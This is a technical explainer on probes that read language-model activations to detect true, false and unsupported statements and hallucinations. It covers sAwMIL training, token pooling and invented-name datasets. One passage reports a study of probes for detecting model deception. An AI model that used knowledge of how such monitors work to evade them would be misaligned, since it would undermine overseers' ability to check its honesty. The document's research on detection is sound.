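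The activation-only version is a better measure of what token selection achieves. It beat Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the last token, in all twelve comparisons. The gap was less than 0.025 in ten of them, and 0.065 and 0.093 in the other two, which both used the 70-billion-parameter model. Each test set held only about 400 answers, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

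Niu and colleagues also replaced the selected tokens with a fixed one and kept the rest of the full version unchanged. In four settings, where answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, the last token reached AUROCs of 0.804 to 0.890, compared with 0.826 to 0.903 for the selected tokens. Selecting tokens instead of using the last one therefore improved AUROC by just under 0.02 on average. The first token did worse, by about 0.05 on average, as expected, because its activation cannot contain information about the rest of the answer.

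### A second test, with longer answers

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) retrained HaMI alongside several other detectors. Their own detector turns each activation into 256 learned features, keeps the highest value of each feature across all tokens, and computes a weighted sum of these maxima. The evidence can come from several tokens, since one feature may peak at a name and another at a date. For comparison, they also built a version that averages each feature across tokens.

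They used the same four datasets, where answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens, and added LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. The table gives AUROCs for the detectors that use only activations. The short-answer figures are averages over the four datasets, and the long-answer figures come from LongFact with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Detector | Short: Llama 8B | Short: Mistral 12B | Short: Llama 70B | Long: Llama 8B | Long: Mistral 12B | Long: Llama 70B |
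|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| HaMI, activations only | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Averaged features | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Highest features | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

On short answers, HaMI and the last-token probe performed about equally well. HaMI was ahead in six of the twelve model-dataset pairs, behind in five and tied in one. On long answers it was ahead every time, by 0.035 to 0.075, including in a further test with a limit of 256 tokens. We would expect this if the last token preserves the relevant information over a few words but loses some of it over several hundred.

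It is less clear that a detector needs to single out a few tokens. The averaged features beat HaMI in 15 of the 18 conditions, even though averaging should dilute a sparse signal. HaMI differs from the averaging detector in more than its choice of tokens, so architecture or tuning could explain this result. The comparison between highest and averaged features is cleaner because those two detectors share their design and tuning budget. The highest features won in all 18 conditions, which supports the idea that a few strong activations carry much of the evidence.

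Fujikawa and Sato give a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that only s of an answer's T tokens are informative and that the others contribute nothing to the features. Averaging then shrinks the effect of each informative token, and with it the gradient, which determines how far training adjusts the weights. Using maxima instead of averages increases the squared size of the gradient by a factor that grows at least in proportion to (T/s)². With two informative tokens out of 200, (T/s)² is 10,000. The proof covers only positive bags, and it assumes that informative tokens are sparse.

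Taking the maximum also works only after the network has learned suitable features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the highest value of each entry in the raw activations across tokens, this did worse than averaging in nine of twelve cases, perhaps because a raw entry can peak at a token for reasons unrelated to correctness.

The results for long answers are the most relevant to the last-token argument, but they are the least certain. GPT-5 mini judged those answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers. At the 1,024-token limit, the training sets for the 12- and 70-billion-parameter models contained only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers. The prompts and the proportion of hallucinated answers also changed with the limit, so comparing the two limits does not isolate the effect of length.

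### Attention probes

An attention probe learns a weight for each token instead of selecting a fixed number of them. It has two vectors of its own, a query q and a value vector v. For activations h₁ to hₙ, the weights and the final score are

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

score = Σᵢ aᵢ(v·hᵢ)

The query determines each token's weight, and v determines what the probe reads from that token. If q·h is 3 for "Latvia" and 0 for the other seven tokens in the Riga statement, "Latvia" gets a weight of 0.74. With the same values in a 200-token text, its weight would be only 0.09. Dilution can therefore affect an attention probe too, unless training makes the query much more selective.

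Du and colleagues credit this form of pooling in MIL to a 2018 paper by Ilse and colleagues. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the single-query version for language-model probes in 2025, and Shabalin and Belrose extended it to several queries. The Gemini version passes each activation through a small neural network before computing the weights. It still takes little compute to run while a model is generating text, because each new token adds only one term to the sum in the numerator and one to the sum in the denominator.

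Most of these probes target something other than truth. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares attention pooling with mean, maximum, last-token and other pooling methods, using layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains each attention probe from three random starting points and averages the three scores. To steer the model, it averages the three value vectors and adds the result to the activations.

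An attention probe learns from the same labels as HaMI, but its formula doesn't require a negative statement to be free of positive tokens. It can also give a high weight to a token that counts against the positive label. This makes it more flexible for mixed texts, but a high weight alone doesn't show that a token carries a truth signal.

Du and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about locating signals this way. They trained an attention-based MIL model on bags of photographs while also training the network that processed the images. By the end, the model classified single photographs no better than chance. They attribute this to the features changing while the model was still learning which instances were important. Truth probes are less prone to this problem because the language model's activations stay fixed during training. However, a network placed before the attention step,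 as in the Gemini design, could bring some of it back.

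## The sparsity constraint and how the probe is trained

Training a sAwMIL probe takes two support vector machines (SVMs). The first learns from whole bags and gives each token a provisional score. A relabelling step then turns the highest scores into labels for individual tokens, and the second SVM, which is the finished probe, learns from those labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted this procedure from Bunescu and Mooney's *Multiple Instance Learning for Sparse Positive Bags* (2007). A positive bag is sparse if only a few of its instances are positive. In one of the paper's examples, the bag is a photograph of a tiger, and most of its regions show background. Bunescu and Mooney call the first stage sMIL, for sparse MIL, and the full procedure sbMIL, where the "b" stands for "balanced". sAwMIL differs from sbMIL only in the relabelling step, where it adds the mask marking the actualised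 part.

The examples below concern a probe for true statements, so each true statement is a positive bag and every other statement is a negative bag.

### Stage 1: one constraint per token or per bag

An ordinary SVM requires positive examples to score at least +1 and negative examples at most −1, apart from slack. This carries over directly to negative bags. All their tokens are negative by definition, so each activation h gets its own constraint:

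h·θ + β ≤ −1 + ξₕ

"The city of Riga is in Estonia." therefore contributes eight constraints, one for each token.

For a positive bag, nobody knows which tokens should score +1. The strictest option is to require every token to score +1, which amounts to giving each token the statement's label. An older method, which Bunescu and Mooney credit to Gärtner and colleagues, requires only that the mean score reach +1. Bunescu and Mooney object that this still treats every token as positive, since labels of +1 and −1 can average 1 only if all are +1.

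sMIL lowers the requirement to fit a bag with a single positive token. Let |B| be the number of tokens. One has the label +1 and the other |B| − 1 have the label −1, so the average label is

[(+1) + (|B| − 1)(−1)] / |B| = (2 − |B|) / |B|

The bag's mean score must reach this value, apart from a slack that belongs to the bag as a whole:

(1/|B|) Σ (h·θ + β) ≥ (2 − |B|)/|B| − ξ_B

| Tokens in the bag | Required mean score | Required total score |
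|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 8 | −0.75 | −6 |
| 100 | −0.98 | −98 |

For a bag of one token, this is the ordinary SVM constraint. As the bag grows, the required mean score falls towards −1, the highest score a negative token may have without slack. The total score must be at least 2 higher than if every token scored −1, which raises the required mean by 1 in a bag of two tokens but by only 0.02 in a bag of 100. Bunescu and Mooney conclude that small positive bags are more informative than large ones.

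The two kinds of constraint work together in the Riga statements. The first six activations of "The city of Riga is in Latvia." also occur in the Estonia statement, where each must score −1 or less, so they total −6 or less. The true statement must total at least −6, so "Latvia" and its full stop must together score 0 or more. "Estonia" and its full stop must together score −2 or less, so the SVM has to find a direction that separates the two endings.

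If both "Latvia" and the full stop carry the signal, the true average label is −0.5, so the required average of −0.75 is lower than it could be. For a bag with at least one positive token, the average sMIL requires is never higher than the true average.

The full problem for stage 1 is:

minimise ½‖θ‖² + (C/N⁻) Σ ξₕ + (C/N⁺) Σ ξ_B

Here N⁻ is the number of tokens in negative bags and N⁺ is the number of positive bags. Dividing by these numbers gives the two groups equal weight overall. With 1,000 true statements and 2,000 others of eight tokens each, one unit of slack for a true statement adds as much to the objective as 16 units of slack for tokens in the other statements.

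Because the probe is linear, stage 1 amounts to an SVM that separates the average activations of true statements from the individual activations of all other statements. The requirement is lower for longer bags to allow for the dilution that averaging causes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's Python package, sawmil, carries out this step. Its *Sparse MIL* module treats each negative token as a bag of one and ignores the mask by default during training, so the mask does not affect the provisional scores.

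The constraint does not force any token to score above zero. A bag of eight tokens that all score −0.7 satisfies it, because their mean is above −0.75. Bunescu and Mooney considered ruling this out by also requiring every token in a positive bag to score either at least +1 or at most −1, apart from slack. If all eight tokens then scored −1 or less, their total would be at most −8, below the −6 that the constraint requires, so at least one token would have to reach +1.

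This extra requirement makes the problem non-convex, so training may not find the best solution. Bunescu and Mooney also found that it often lowered performance when they combined it with a fixed share of positive instances. They left it out of sbMIL, and sAwMIL also omits it. Leaving it out does limited harm because the next stage uses only the order of the scores. Even if all of a bag's tokens have negative scores, the least negative can still rank near the top.

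### Stage 2: turning scores into token labels

Stage 2 uses the first SVM to score every token in every positive bag and pools the scores. A setting called η, greater than 0 and at most 1, represents the share of these tokens that one expects to be positive. The threshold q is the (1 − η) quantile of the pooled scores, which means that a share η of the tokens score q or higher. With s for a token's score and m for its mask value, the new label is:

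+1 if s ≥ q and m = 1, and −1 otherwise

sbMIL uses only the first condition. In both methods, all tokens in negative bags keep the label −1.

The statements "Riga is in Latvia." and "Quito is in Ecuador." are both true. In this example, each word and each full stop is one token, and the scores below are invented. We also assume that the training data contain no false statement about Quito, so no constraint has pushed down the score of the token "Quito".

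| Token | Score | In the mask | Passes at η = 0.3 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga | −0.2 | no | no | −1 |
| is | −1.1 | no | no | −1 |
| in | −0.9 | no | no | −1 |
| Latvia | 0.8 | yes | yes | +1 |
| full stop | 0.5 | yes | yes | +1 |
| Quito | −0.1 | no | yes | −1 |
| is | −1.0 | no | no | −1 |
| in | −0.8 | no | no | −1 |
| Ecuador | −0.3 | yes | no | −1 |
| full stop | −0.4 | yes | no | −1 |

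For five tokens, stage 1 requires a mean score of at least (2 − 5)/5 = −0.6. The Riga statement has a mean of −0.18 and the Quito statement −0.52, so both satisfy the constraint without needing slack, even though all the Quito statement's scores are negative.

With η = 0.3, three of the ten tokens pass the threshold: "Latvia", the full stop after it, and "Quito". The mask then excludes "Quito". This leaves the Riga statement with two positive tokens and the Quito statement with none, although a positive bag must contain at least one. "Ecuador" completes a true claim but gets the same label as "Estonia" in the false statement about Riga.

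There are two causes. The threshold is the same for all bags, so a statement with generally high scores can take places from one with lower scores. The quantile also counts tokens outside the mask, so "Quito" took one of the three places, and no other token replaced it after the mask excluded it.

Other multiple-instance methods prevent this outcome. Bunescu and Mooney describe mi-SVM, which Andrews and colleagues published in 2003. It first gives every instance its bag's label, then alternates between training an SVM and relabelling the instances in positive bags. If a positive bag has no positive instance left, it labels the highest-scoring one positive. In the Quito statement, that rule would select "Quito", or "Ecuador" with the mask. HaMI, the hallucination detector, avoids the problem by selecting at least one token from every answer.

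The pooled threshold does have one advantage, in that it can skip true statements about towns the model has learned nothing about. If every bag had to contain a positive token, training would label some activations from these statements as true even though they carry no truth signal. But the pooled threshold also skips statements with a weak but real signal, and it relabels their tokens as negative rather than setting them aside. Leaving every statement without a positive token out of stage 3 would at least keep it from misleading the final classifier.

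### Stage 3: the final classifier

Stage 3 drops the bags and fits an ordinary SVM to all the tokens, using the labels from stage 2. This gives a direction θ and an intercept β that score any single activation. Training on individual tokens matches how people use the probe, which has to score tokens one at a time. The first SVM learned only from averages of true statements.

Errors from stage 2 carry over into this fit. If the final SVM scored "Ecuador" at 0.6, the slack would be 0.4 with the correct label, since a positive token should reach +1, but 1.6 with the incorrect label of −1. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the score, which also tends to lower the scores of other tokens that complete a true claim. A few such errors matter little among thousands of tokens, but many would weaken the direction.

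Positive tokens are also rare at this stage. In Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's dataset of city statements, 2,768 of 7,252 statements (38%) are true. If η is 0.1 and the statements are of similar length, at most 3.8% of all tokens get a positive label. Stage 1 gives the positive and negative groups equal total weight, but the stage 3 formula weights every token equally. Positive tokens therefore have only about 4% of the total weight, which may push the intercept down until few tokens score above zero. Later calibration can move the threshold but cannot correct a poor direction.

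Because both SVM problems are convex and the relabelling rule is fixed, the same data and settings lead to the same direction, whereas a neural network such as HaMI's can reach different weights from different random starting points. But sAwMIL relabels the tokens only once, while mi-SVM repeats the relabelling until no label changes. If stage 2 of sAwMIL gives "Ecuador" the wrong label, stage 3 cannot correct it.

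sawmil classifies a statement by its highest token score, predicting the positive class if that score is at least zero. In the experiments, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combine the scores of three such probes before assigning a label.

### What η and the mask change

Bunescu and Mooney introduced η to adjust sbMIL to the density of positive instances in positive bags. Copying the bag's label to every instance works well when positive bags are rich in positive instances, and a high η brings sbMIL close to this. They expect a low η to work better when positive instances are very sparse. They suggest estimating η from a small set of individually labeled instances, or choosing the value that does best on separate development data.

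With the mask, the two settings give four kinds of probe:

| | η = 1 | η below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | every token of a true statement is positive | sbMIL |
| Mask | every masked token of a true statement is positive | sAwMIL |

At η = 1, every token passes the threshold, so the scores from stage 1 have no effect. With a mask, sAwMIL then reduces to an ordinary SVM on the masked tokens, which could serve as a baseline for the multiple-instance part.

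In the worked example, the mask takes over well before η reaches 1:

| η | Tokens above the threshold | Positive labels after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | "Latvia" |
| 0.3 | 3 | "Latvia" and its full stop |
| 0.5 | 5 | the same two, and "Ecuador" |
| 0.6 | 6 | both countries and both full stops |
| 1 | 10 | both countries and both full stops |

If η is too small, some true statements end up with no positive tokens. In true statements of eight tokens, η = 0.1 selects an average of 0.8 tokens per statement, so at least one statement in five has no positive token, whatever the scores. Labelling both "Latvia" and its full stop in every such statement would require an η of at least 0.25, or more if early words also score highly. The selected tokens are the easiest for stage 1 to classify, so the final classifier may learn mainly from statements about well-known places.

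If η is too large, tokens without a truth signal are treated as positive. Without a mask, these would include words such as "city" and "is", and setting η = 1 would bring back the contradictory labels that come from copying. The mask confines this error to the actualised part, but some tokens there can also be uninformative. For example, in a claim that a drug treats acute bronchitis, "acute" could begin the names of many other diseases. The closing full stop may also lack the signal.

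The mask probably matters more for some classes than for others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad keep each statement and its negation in the same part of the data, so the same probe trains on "The city of Riga is located in Latvia." as a positive bag and "The city of Riga is not located in Latvia." as a negative bag. Their shared opening, "The city of Riga is", has to score −1 or less in the negative bag, so stage 1 already discourages the probe from using it.

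This safeguard does not apply to statements about invented cities, because both the statement and its negation belong to the class "neither". The name Staakess therefore occurs only in positive bags for that class's probe. Stage 1 could give the name a high score without violating any constraint, and a probe without a mask might just learn to recognise strange names. The mask labels the name negative, but the activations over the invented country that follows may still reflect how unfamiliar the words are.

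The account of sAwMIL's training does not give a value for η. The sawmil package sets η to 0.1 by default and min_pos_ratio, whose name suggests a minimum share of positive tokens, to 0.05. On the package's page, *sAwMIL*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) set η to 0.95 in an example where all the items in a bag are relevant. We can't tell from these values what η they used for the truth probes.

No one appears to have published an ablation of η or the mask, meaning a test that changes only one of them. The closest comparison is between sAwMIL and a three-class SVM trained on last tokens. When both could use all the tokens of a test statement, sAwMIL did better in 46 of the 48 combinations of 16 models and three datasets. However, the SVM then had to score mid-sentence tokens, which it had never seen in training, so sAwMIL's advantage may come from training on all tokens rather than from the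 sparsity constraint, the mask or η.

Bunescu and Mooney's results offer some indirect support. They built 670 positive bags and 1,040 negative bags from pairs of proteins mentioned in medical abstracts. Each positive bag had exactly one pair that the text described as interacting. They also tested their approach on photographs of animals and other standard datasets. It was more accurate than the best multiple-instance methods of the time when positive bags were sparse, and competitive when they were not. But they filled the artificial bags with randomly chosen negative pairs, whereas the activations in a sentence depend on one another. A method that can find one interacting pair among unrelated ones may do less well when several neighbouring tokens carry parts of the same signal.

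### Sparse tokens and sparse features

"Sparse" in sAwMIL refers to tokens, not to features (the thousands of entries in each activation). The probe's direction θ can give weight to every feature. Probes that are sparse over features use only a few of them and may read only the last token.

The SVM's penalty, ½‖θ‖², discourages large weights but rarely makes a weight exactly zero. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, removes weak features by setting their weights to zero and keeps strong ones. Suppose a single weight w would fit the data best at 0.3, and training minimises ½(w − 0.3)² plus a penalty. With a squared penalty of ½·0.5·w², the best weight is 0.2. With an L1 penalty of 0.5·|w|, it is 0, because moving the weight away from zero increases the penalty by more than it reduces the squared-error term. A weight that would fit best at 2 stays nonzero under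 both penalties, at about 1.33 with the squared penalty and 1.5 with the L1 penalty.

Researchers can also set the number of features directly by limiting the probe to k neurons, or entries of the activation, perhaps those whose averages differ most between true and false statements. If the probe works with a small k, they can examine each entry individually, which is much easier than interpreting a direction in 4,096 dimensions.

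Limiting the number of entries can make a probe much less accurate if the signal is spread out. Suppose the averages for true and false statements differ by only 0.1 standard deviations on each of 4,096 entries, and the entries vary independently and follow normal distributions. With balanced classes, the best probe is right 52% of the time using one entry, 69% using 100, and 99.9% using all of them. A weak result from a probe limited to k neurons may therefore mean only that the model does not store truth in a few neurons.

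Sparse truth probes date back to at least 2023, when Liu and colleagues trained probes with a sparse objective alongside their ordinary linear probes, following earlier work by Voita and Titov. Both kinds used the final activation of a question and its answer, so the sparse objective reduced the number of features but did not select tokens.

One can also train a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder. A model represents more concepts than an activation has entries, so several concepts may share the same entries. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. A probe on these features has sparse inputs, but its weights need not be sparse without an L1 penalty or a limit on how many are nonzero. It also loses any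 information that the autoencoder fails to preserve.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make deception easier to detect. They trained the same kinds of probe on ordinary activations from Gemma-2-27B and on features from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. They expected the features to isolate the signal more cleanly, but the two sets of probes performed about equally well.

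This is a weak test of sparse features for truth probes because it covers one model and concerns deception, which involves more than whether a statement is true. In another model that Moustafa and colleagues tested, most of their probes on ordinary activations did no better than chance on average. If the Gemma probes did as poorly, equal performance would not show that the sparse features had preserved a useful signal. The result still gives some reason to doubt that changing the features alone will make a weak detector reliable.

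The study also shows that sparsity in features is independent of sparsity in tokens. Moustafa and colleagues used sparse features without sparsity in tokens, training their probes on individual tokens of each response and averaging the activations of the whole response when testing them. sAwMIL is sparse in tokens but not in features. One could add sparse features to it by replacing its activations with autoencoder features or by using an L1 penalty in its final SVM. The penalty would reduce the number of features in the probe without changing which tokens get positive labels.

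## True, false and neither: three one-versus-all probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad run the three training stages separately for true, false and neither. Each run produces a probe for one class, and they combine the three probes into one classifier. Whether the "neither" probe measures what its name suggests depends on how they define the class and which statements they use as examples.

### Support for a statement and for its negation

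Let φ be a statement, ¬φ its negation and K the knowledge that the model retained from training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write P(φ | K) for the support that K gives to φ. They define the classes with two thresholds, ζ and ξ, each greater than 0 and at most 1:

- true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

With both thresholds at 0.7 and some invented values for support, three statements would come out as follows.

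| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.95 | 0.02 | true |
| Riga is in Estonia | 0.03 | 0.94 | false |
| Bissau is in Congo, for a model that never met the name Bissau | 0.05 | 0.10 | neither |

"Support" has to mean evidence about this particular claim, although the notation suggests probability. Ordinary probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, but the last row adds up to 0.15. Ordinary probabilities would also put the Bissau statement in the wrong class. There are nearly 200 countries, so a model that has no information about Bissau could still assign a probability of about 99% to Bissau not being in Congo, which would make the statement false by definition. The definition doesn't say how to measure support.

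It also allows a statement to count as both true and false, if the statement and its negation both reach their thresholds. Neither problem prevents training the probes, because each statement comes with one of three labels and training doesn't use ζ or ξ.

### What neither does not cover

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate the classes. sAwMIL predicts "neither" when it finds evidence of missing support, and it can use conformal prediction to abstain when its evidence is unclear. The two-class probes in the same experiments cannot make this distinction; when the mean-difference probe abstains from choosing between true and false, the statement counts as neither.

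Contested claims are harder to classify. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list them among the statements for which a model has too little support either way, but a model trained on a thousand articles for a claim and a thousand against it has plenty of evidence on both sides. Their datasets contain no contested claims, so the results don't show how the probes would classify one.

A question or command makes no claim, so it has no negation and the definition doesn't apply to it. Ideally, none of the three probes would respond to one. None did in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's example, so the is-neither probe was not responding there to all text that is neither true nor false.

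### What each probe learns to reject

A one-versus-all probe treats one class as positive and merges the others into a single negative class. In the full dataset of city statements, the three probes divide the same 7,252 statements like this:

| Probe | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| is-true | 2,768 true | 4,484 false or neither |
| is-false | 2,732 false | 4,520 true or neither |
| is-neither | 1,752 neither | 5,500 true or false |

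The is-true probe must reject false statements and statements about invented places. That makes it a different probe from one that only has to tell true from false, as a small example shows. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for neither. The second is 1 if the names are unfamiliar and 0 otherwise. All true statements then lie at (1, 0), all false ones at (−1, 0) and all neither statements at (0, 1). The SVMs with the widest margins are:

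| Probe | Direction θ | Constant β | Score of true | Score of false | Score of neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is-true | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| is-false | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| is-neither | (0, 2) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe that used only the first entry could not pick out the neither statements, because they lie between the true and false ones. An is-neither probe that works must also use some other difference, which here is the unfamiliarity of the names. The is-true and is-false probes use it too. Their directions are at right angles even though the first entry puts true and false statements at opposite ends of one axis, so a right angle between two such probes doesn't show that a model represents truth and falsehood on separate axes.

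### From three scores to three probabilities

The three SVMs are separate, so a score of 0.5 may be strong evidence from one and weak evidence from another. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put the scores on a common scale with softmax regression. For a probe k with score s, it computes

z = a·s + b

where a stretches the score and b shifts it. Each class has its own a and b, which the regression fits to the labels. The probability of class k is then

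p = exp(z) / (the sum of exp(z) over all three classes)

Suppose a statement scores 1.2 on is-true, −0.9 on is-false and −0.4 on is-neither, and that a is 2 and b is 0 for every class. The values of z are 2.4, −1.8 and −0.8, and their exponentials are 11.02, 0.17 and 0.45, which add up to 11.64. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.95 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.04 for neither.

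With the same constants, two less clear statements might look like this:

| | Scores (true, false, neither) | Probabilities (true, false, neither) |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes accept | 0.6, −1.1, 0.4 | 0.59, 0.02, 0.39 |
| No probe accepts | −0.8, −1.4, −1.2 | 0.57, 0.17, 0.26 |

Both statements get nearly the same probability of being true, although every probe rejects the second. A softmax depends only on the differences between the values of z, so its output doesn't show that all three scores were low. The separate probes may rightly reject text that makes no claim, but the combined probabilities must still add up to one.

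The three scores may also come from different tokens. If each probe uses its highest token score, as the sawmil package does for a single probe, the is-true score might come from a country's name and the is-neither score from the full stop.

### The three datasets

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets, each on a different subject. Every statement relates two things, such as a city and a country, and about half the statements contain "not".

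| | City Locations | Medical Indications | Word Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GeoNames, a geographical database | DrugBank, a database of drugs | WordsAPI, a dictionary |
| Template | "The city of [city] is (not) located in [country]." | "[drug] is (not) indicated for the treatment of [disease]." | "[word] is (not) a type of [type]." and two others |
| True: affirmative / negated | 1,392 / 1,376 | 1,522 / 1,439 | 1,269 / 1,251 |
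| False: affirmative / negated | 1,358 / 1,374 | 1,419 / 1,523 | 1,223 / 1,257 |
| Neither: affirmative / negated | 876 / 876 | 478 / 522 | 1,747 / 1,753 |
| Total | 7,252 | 6,903 | 8,500 |
| Training / calibration / test | 3,999 / 1,398 / 1,855 | 3,849 / 1,327 / 1,727 | 4,717 / 1,628 / 2,155 |

"The city of Riga is not located in Estonia" is a true negated statement. The word "not" is about equally common in true and false statements, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. The probe can't rely on the association between a city and its country either. The negation of a neither statement is also neither, because a model that has no information about a city has no more basis for denying that the city is in a given country than for affirming it.

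Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad started with cities of at least 30,000 inhabitants, then took the 700 most populous and another 700 at random from the rest. Where several countries have a city of the same name, pairing the name with any of those countries counts as true. The dataset therefore includes more obscure and more ambiguous places than Marks and Tegmark's.

For the medical statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad listed a phrase from a drug's entry as a disease only if two language-processing tools agreed that it named one. To create a false statement, they paired the drug with a disease that shared no words with any on its list. However, they read only the first sentence of the drug's description of uses, so the list would omit any condition named only in a later sentence, and a correct pairing could be labelled false.

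The dictionary statements use nouns from a random 10% sample of WordsAPI. They follow three templates, in which a word is a type of something, a synonym of something, or an instance of something, as a particular star is an instance of a star. Some of the statements are awkward, such as "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay."

### Inventing names with a Markov chain

The neither statements need names that no model has met, but random letters would be too easy to recognise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore generate names with a Markov chain, which builds a word step by step and chooses each step from the previous one alone. They break real names into overlapping groups of letters and count how often one group follows another. The probability of moving from group i to group j is

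count(i → j) / (the number of times any group follows i)

Suppose a chain builds names from pairs of letters, and the only real names are Milan and Manila. Both begin with M, so the first pair is "mi" or "ma", each with probability ½. "Mi" leads to "il" and then to "la". After "la", Milan continues with "an" while Manila ends, so each option also has probability ½. The chain produces "Mila" with probability ½ · ½ = ¼, and "Milanila" with probability 1/16.

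Mila is a real city in Algeria, so the names need checking. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used groups of two letters for countries and three for everything else, and then filtered the results.

| Invented names | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |
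| Nouns | 4,000 | 3,305 | no search |

They first checked city names against GeoNames, including its alternative spellings. In the web search, they removed a name if the results showed a real name that differed by only one or two letters. They checked nouns only against word lists, so a recent or specialised word could have survived. Finally, they paired the names at random and added a term such as "Republic of" or "Island" to a quarter of the country names. The results include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

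The 876 affirmative statements use 219 city names and 138 country names, so on average each city appears in four statements and each country in more than six. The rule for dividing the data keeps each pair of names within one part, but an invented city such as Staakess can still appear in training with one country and in the test with another. An is-neither probe could therefore do well partly by remembering the invented names. Testing it on another dataset with different invented names rules this out, but the probe could still be recognising unfamiliar names in general.

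### Missing support or unfamiliar names

Every "neither" statement contains two invented names, while the true and false statements contain none. The "neither" class can therefore be described equally well as claims the model has no support for or as statements with names it doesn't recognise.

For drugs, the filters make real and invented names easier to tell apart. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a real drug only if a biomedical tool classified its name as a chemical, and kept an invented one only if the tool did not. If the tool can separate the two groups without information about what the drugs treat, a probe may well be able to do the same using a language model's activations.

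Language models represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the cases in between. They ran sparse autoencoders on the activation at the last token of each name, looking for features that were active for one group but not the other.

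Some features separated the groups well for all four kinds of entity, especially in the middle layers. The best "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan", a city called Anthon and a film called *20 Angry Men*. "Unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

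The features also affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the small Gemma model, it refused to answer nearly every question in a set of 100, and it could refuse even when asked about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing how much later attention heads attend to the name, including some heads that normally retrieve facts about the named entity.

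So a linear probe could use an existing signal for unfamiliar names. The mask does not prevent this, because it includes "Marbate", and Ferrando and colleagues found such features at the last token of a name.

A model can recognise a name and still lack support for a claim about it, although the two are closely related, since a model whose training data never mentioned Staakess has no basis for saying where it is. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, at a token just before the model's answer, that was higher when the answer would be wrong. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732 in a 2-billion-parameter chat model. This suggests that a model can represent doubt about an answer separately from doubt about a name, and in a different place. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) also reads two positions: the last token of an entity's name, to test whether the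 model has information about the entity, and the token before the answer, to predict how specific the answer will be.

Two kinds of statement would help to show whether the probe detects missing support or just strange names. The first is certainly true but contains an unfamiliar name, such as "Everyone who lives in Staakess lives in Staakess". The probe should flag it only if it detects strange names. The second is an obscure claim about a famous place, such as one about the number of lamp posts in Riga, which the model almost certainly doesn't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not include either kind. They acknowledge that their invented statements are only a substitute for missing knowledge, and suggest more natural examples, such as facts that became known after a model's training.

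### Changing the definition of truth

Fiction provides statements that are neither true nor false but use familiar names. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a popular cartoon, so the claim is probably in a model's training data, but it isn't a fact about the world. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Dies, Maynard and colleagues including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, compared such statements with ones that use invented names in 16 models. A later version, renamed *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. The figures below come from that version.

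Dies and colleagues asked how stable a truth probe remains when one changes which statements count as true. They added fictional statements to all three datasets: cities from books, films and games, drugs and diseases from fiction, and words from Roald Dahl's stories and from the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. They also generated a second set of invented names with a Markov chain based on the fictional ones, so that spelling alone would not separate fictional statements from invented ones. The experiment had three steps:

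1. Train a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, which includes the false, fictional and invented statements and some random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations.
2. Relabel one of these groups as true, for example the fictional statements, and train the probe again at the same layer.
3. Apply both probes to the same held-out true statements, and find those that the first probe accepts and the second rejects.

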